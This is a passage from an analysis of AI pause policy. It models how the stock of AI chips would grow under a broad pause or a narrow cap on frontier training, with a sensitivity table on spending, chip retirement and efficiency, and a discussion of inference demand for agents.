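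The main objection to this comparison is that AI depends on chips, which improve whether or not anyone trains frontier models. Gamers paid for better graphics chips for years while neural networks were out of favour, and AlexNet's success in 2012 came partly from those chips. That is a better precedent for overhang than any of Heninger's, although the neglect came from scientific opinion rather than a ban. However, as RobertM argued, chips improve because customers buy them. Fast cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, and the largest training runs are a fairly small part of the market for accelerators, so a narrow cap resembles that case. A broad pause would remove much more of the demand for accelerators.

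Heninger's failure to find examples of overhang is only moderate evidence against it, because few of the technologies he examined had ever faced an external pause. He concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. The model's results are much the same for a broad pause, but not for a narrow cap.

### The assumption that matters most

This table changes one assumption at a time for a pause on all frontier research. The starting stock is 100.

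| Assumption changed | Stock after 3 years | Stock after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 213 | 1,130 |
| Spending falls by 90% instead of 60% | 134 | 320 |
| Spending stays at its 2026 level | 371 | 2,740 |
| Owners retire 25% of chips a year instead of 10% | 161 | 810 |
| Owners retire 3% of chips a year | 242 | 1,370 |
| Chips stop getting more cost-effective | 165 | 210 |

Spending on chips affects capacity most. Over three years, the stock differs by 237 between a 90% spending cut and no cut, but by only 81 across plausible retirement rates. Over ten years, improvements in chips matter almost as much as spending, because without them the stock would only about double.

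How much the pause reduces capacity also depends on what buyers would have done without it. If spending had stopped growing in 2026 anyway, the unpaused stock would have reached only about 369 after three years. The stock under the broad pause would then be 58% of the unpaused stock instead of 25%.

Demand for inference determines most of the spending during a broad pause, and it is hard to predict even from good data. Epoch AI expected a shortage of compute, especially for AI agents, which would keep shipments high. But newer chips are also much better at running agents than their ratings in H100-equivalents would imply. Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do about 77% more of this work. If that continued, agents' use of AI would have to grow by 77% a year to keep the same amount of compute busy,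 and faster before anyone needed to buy more.
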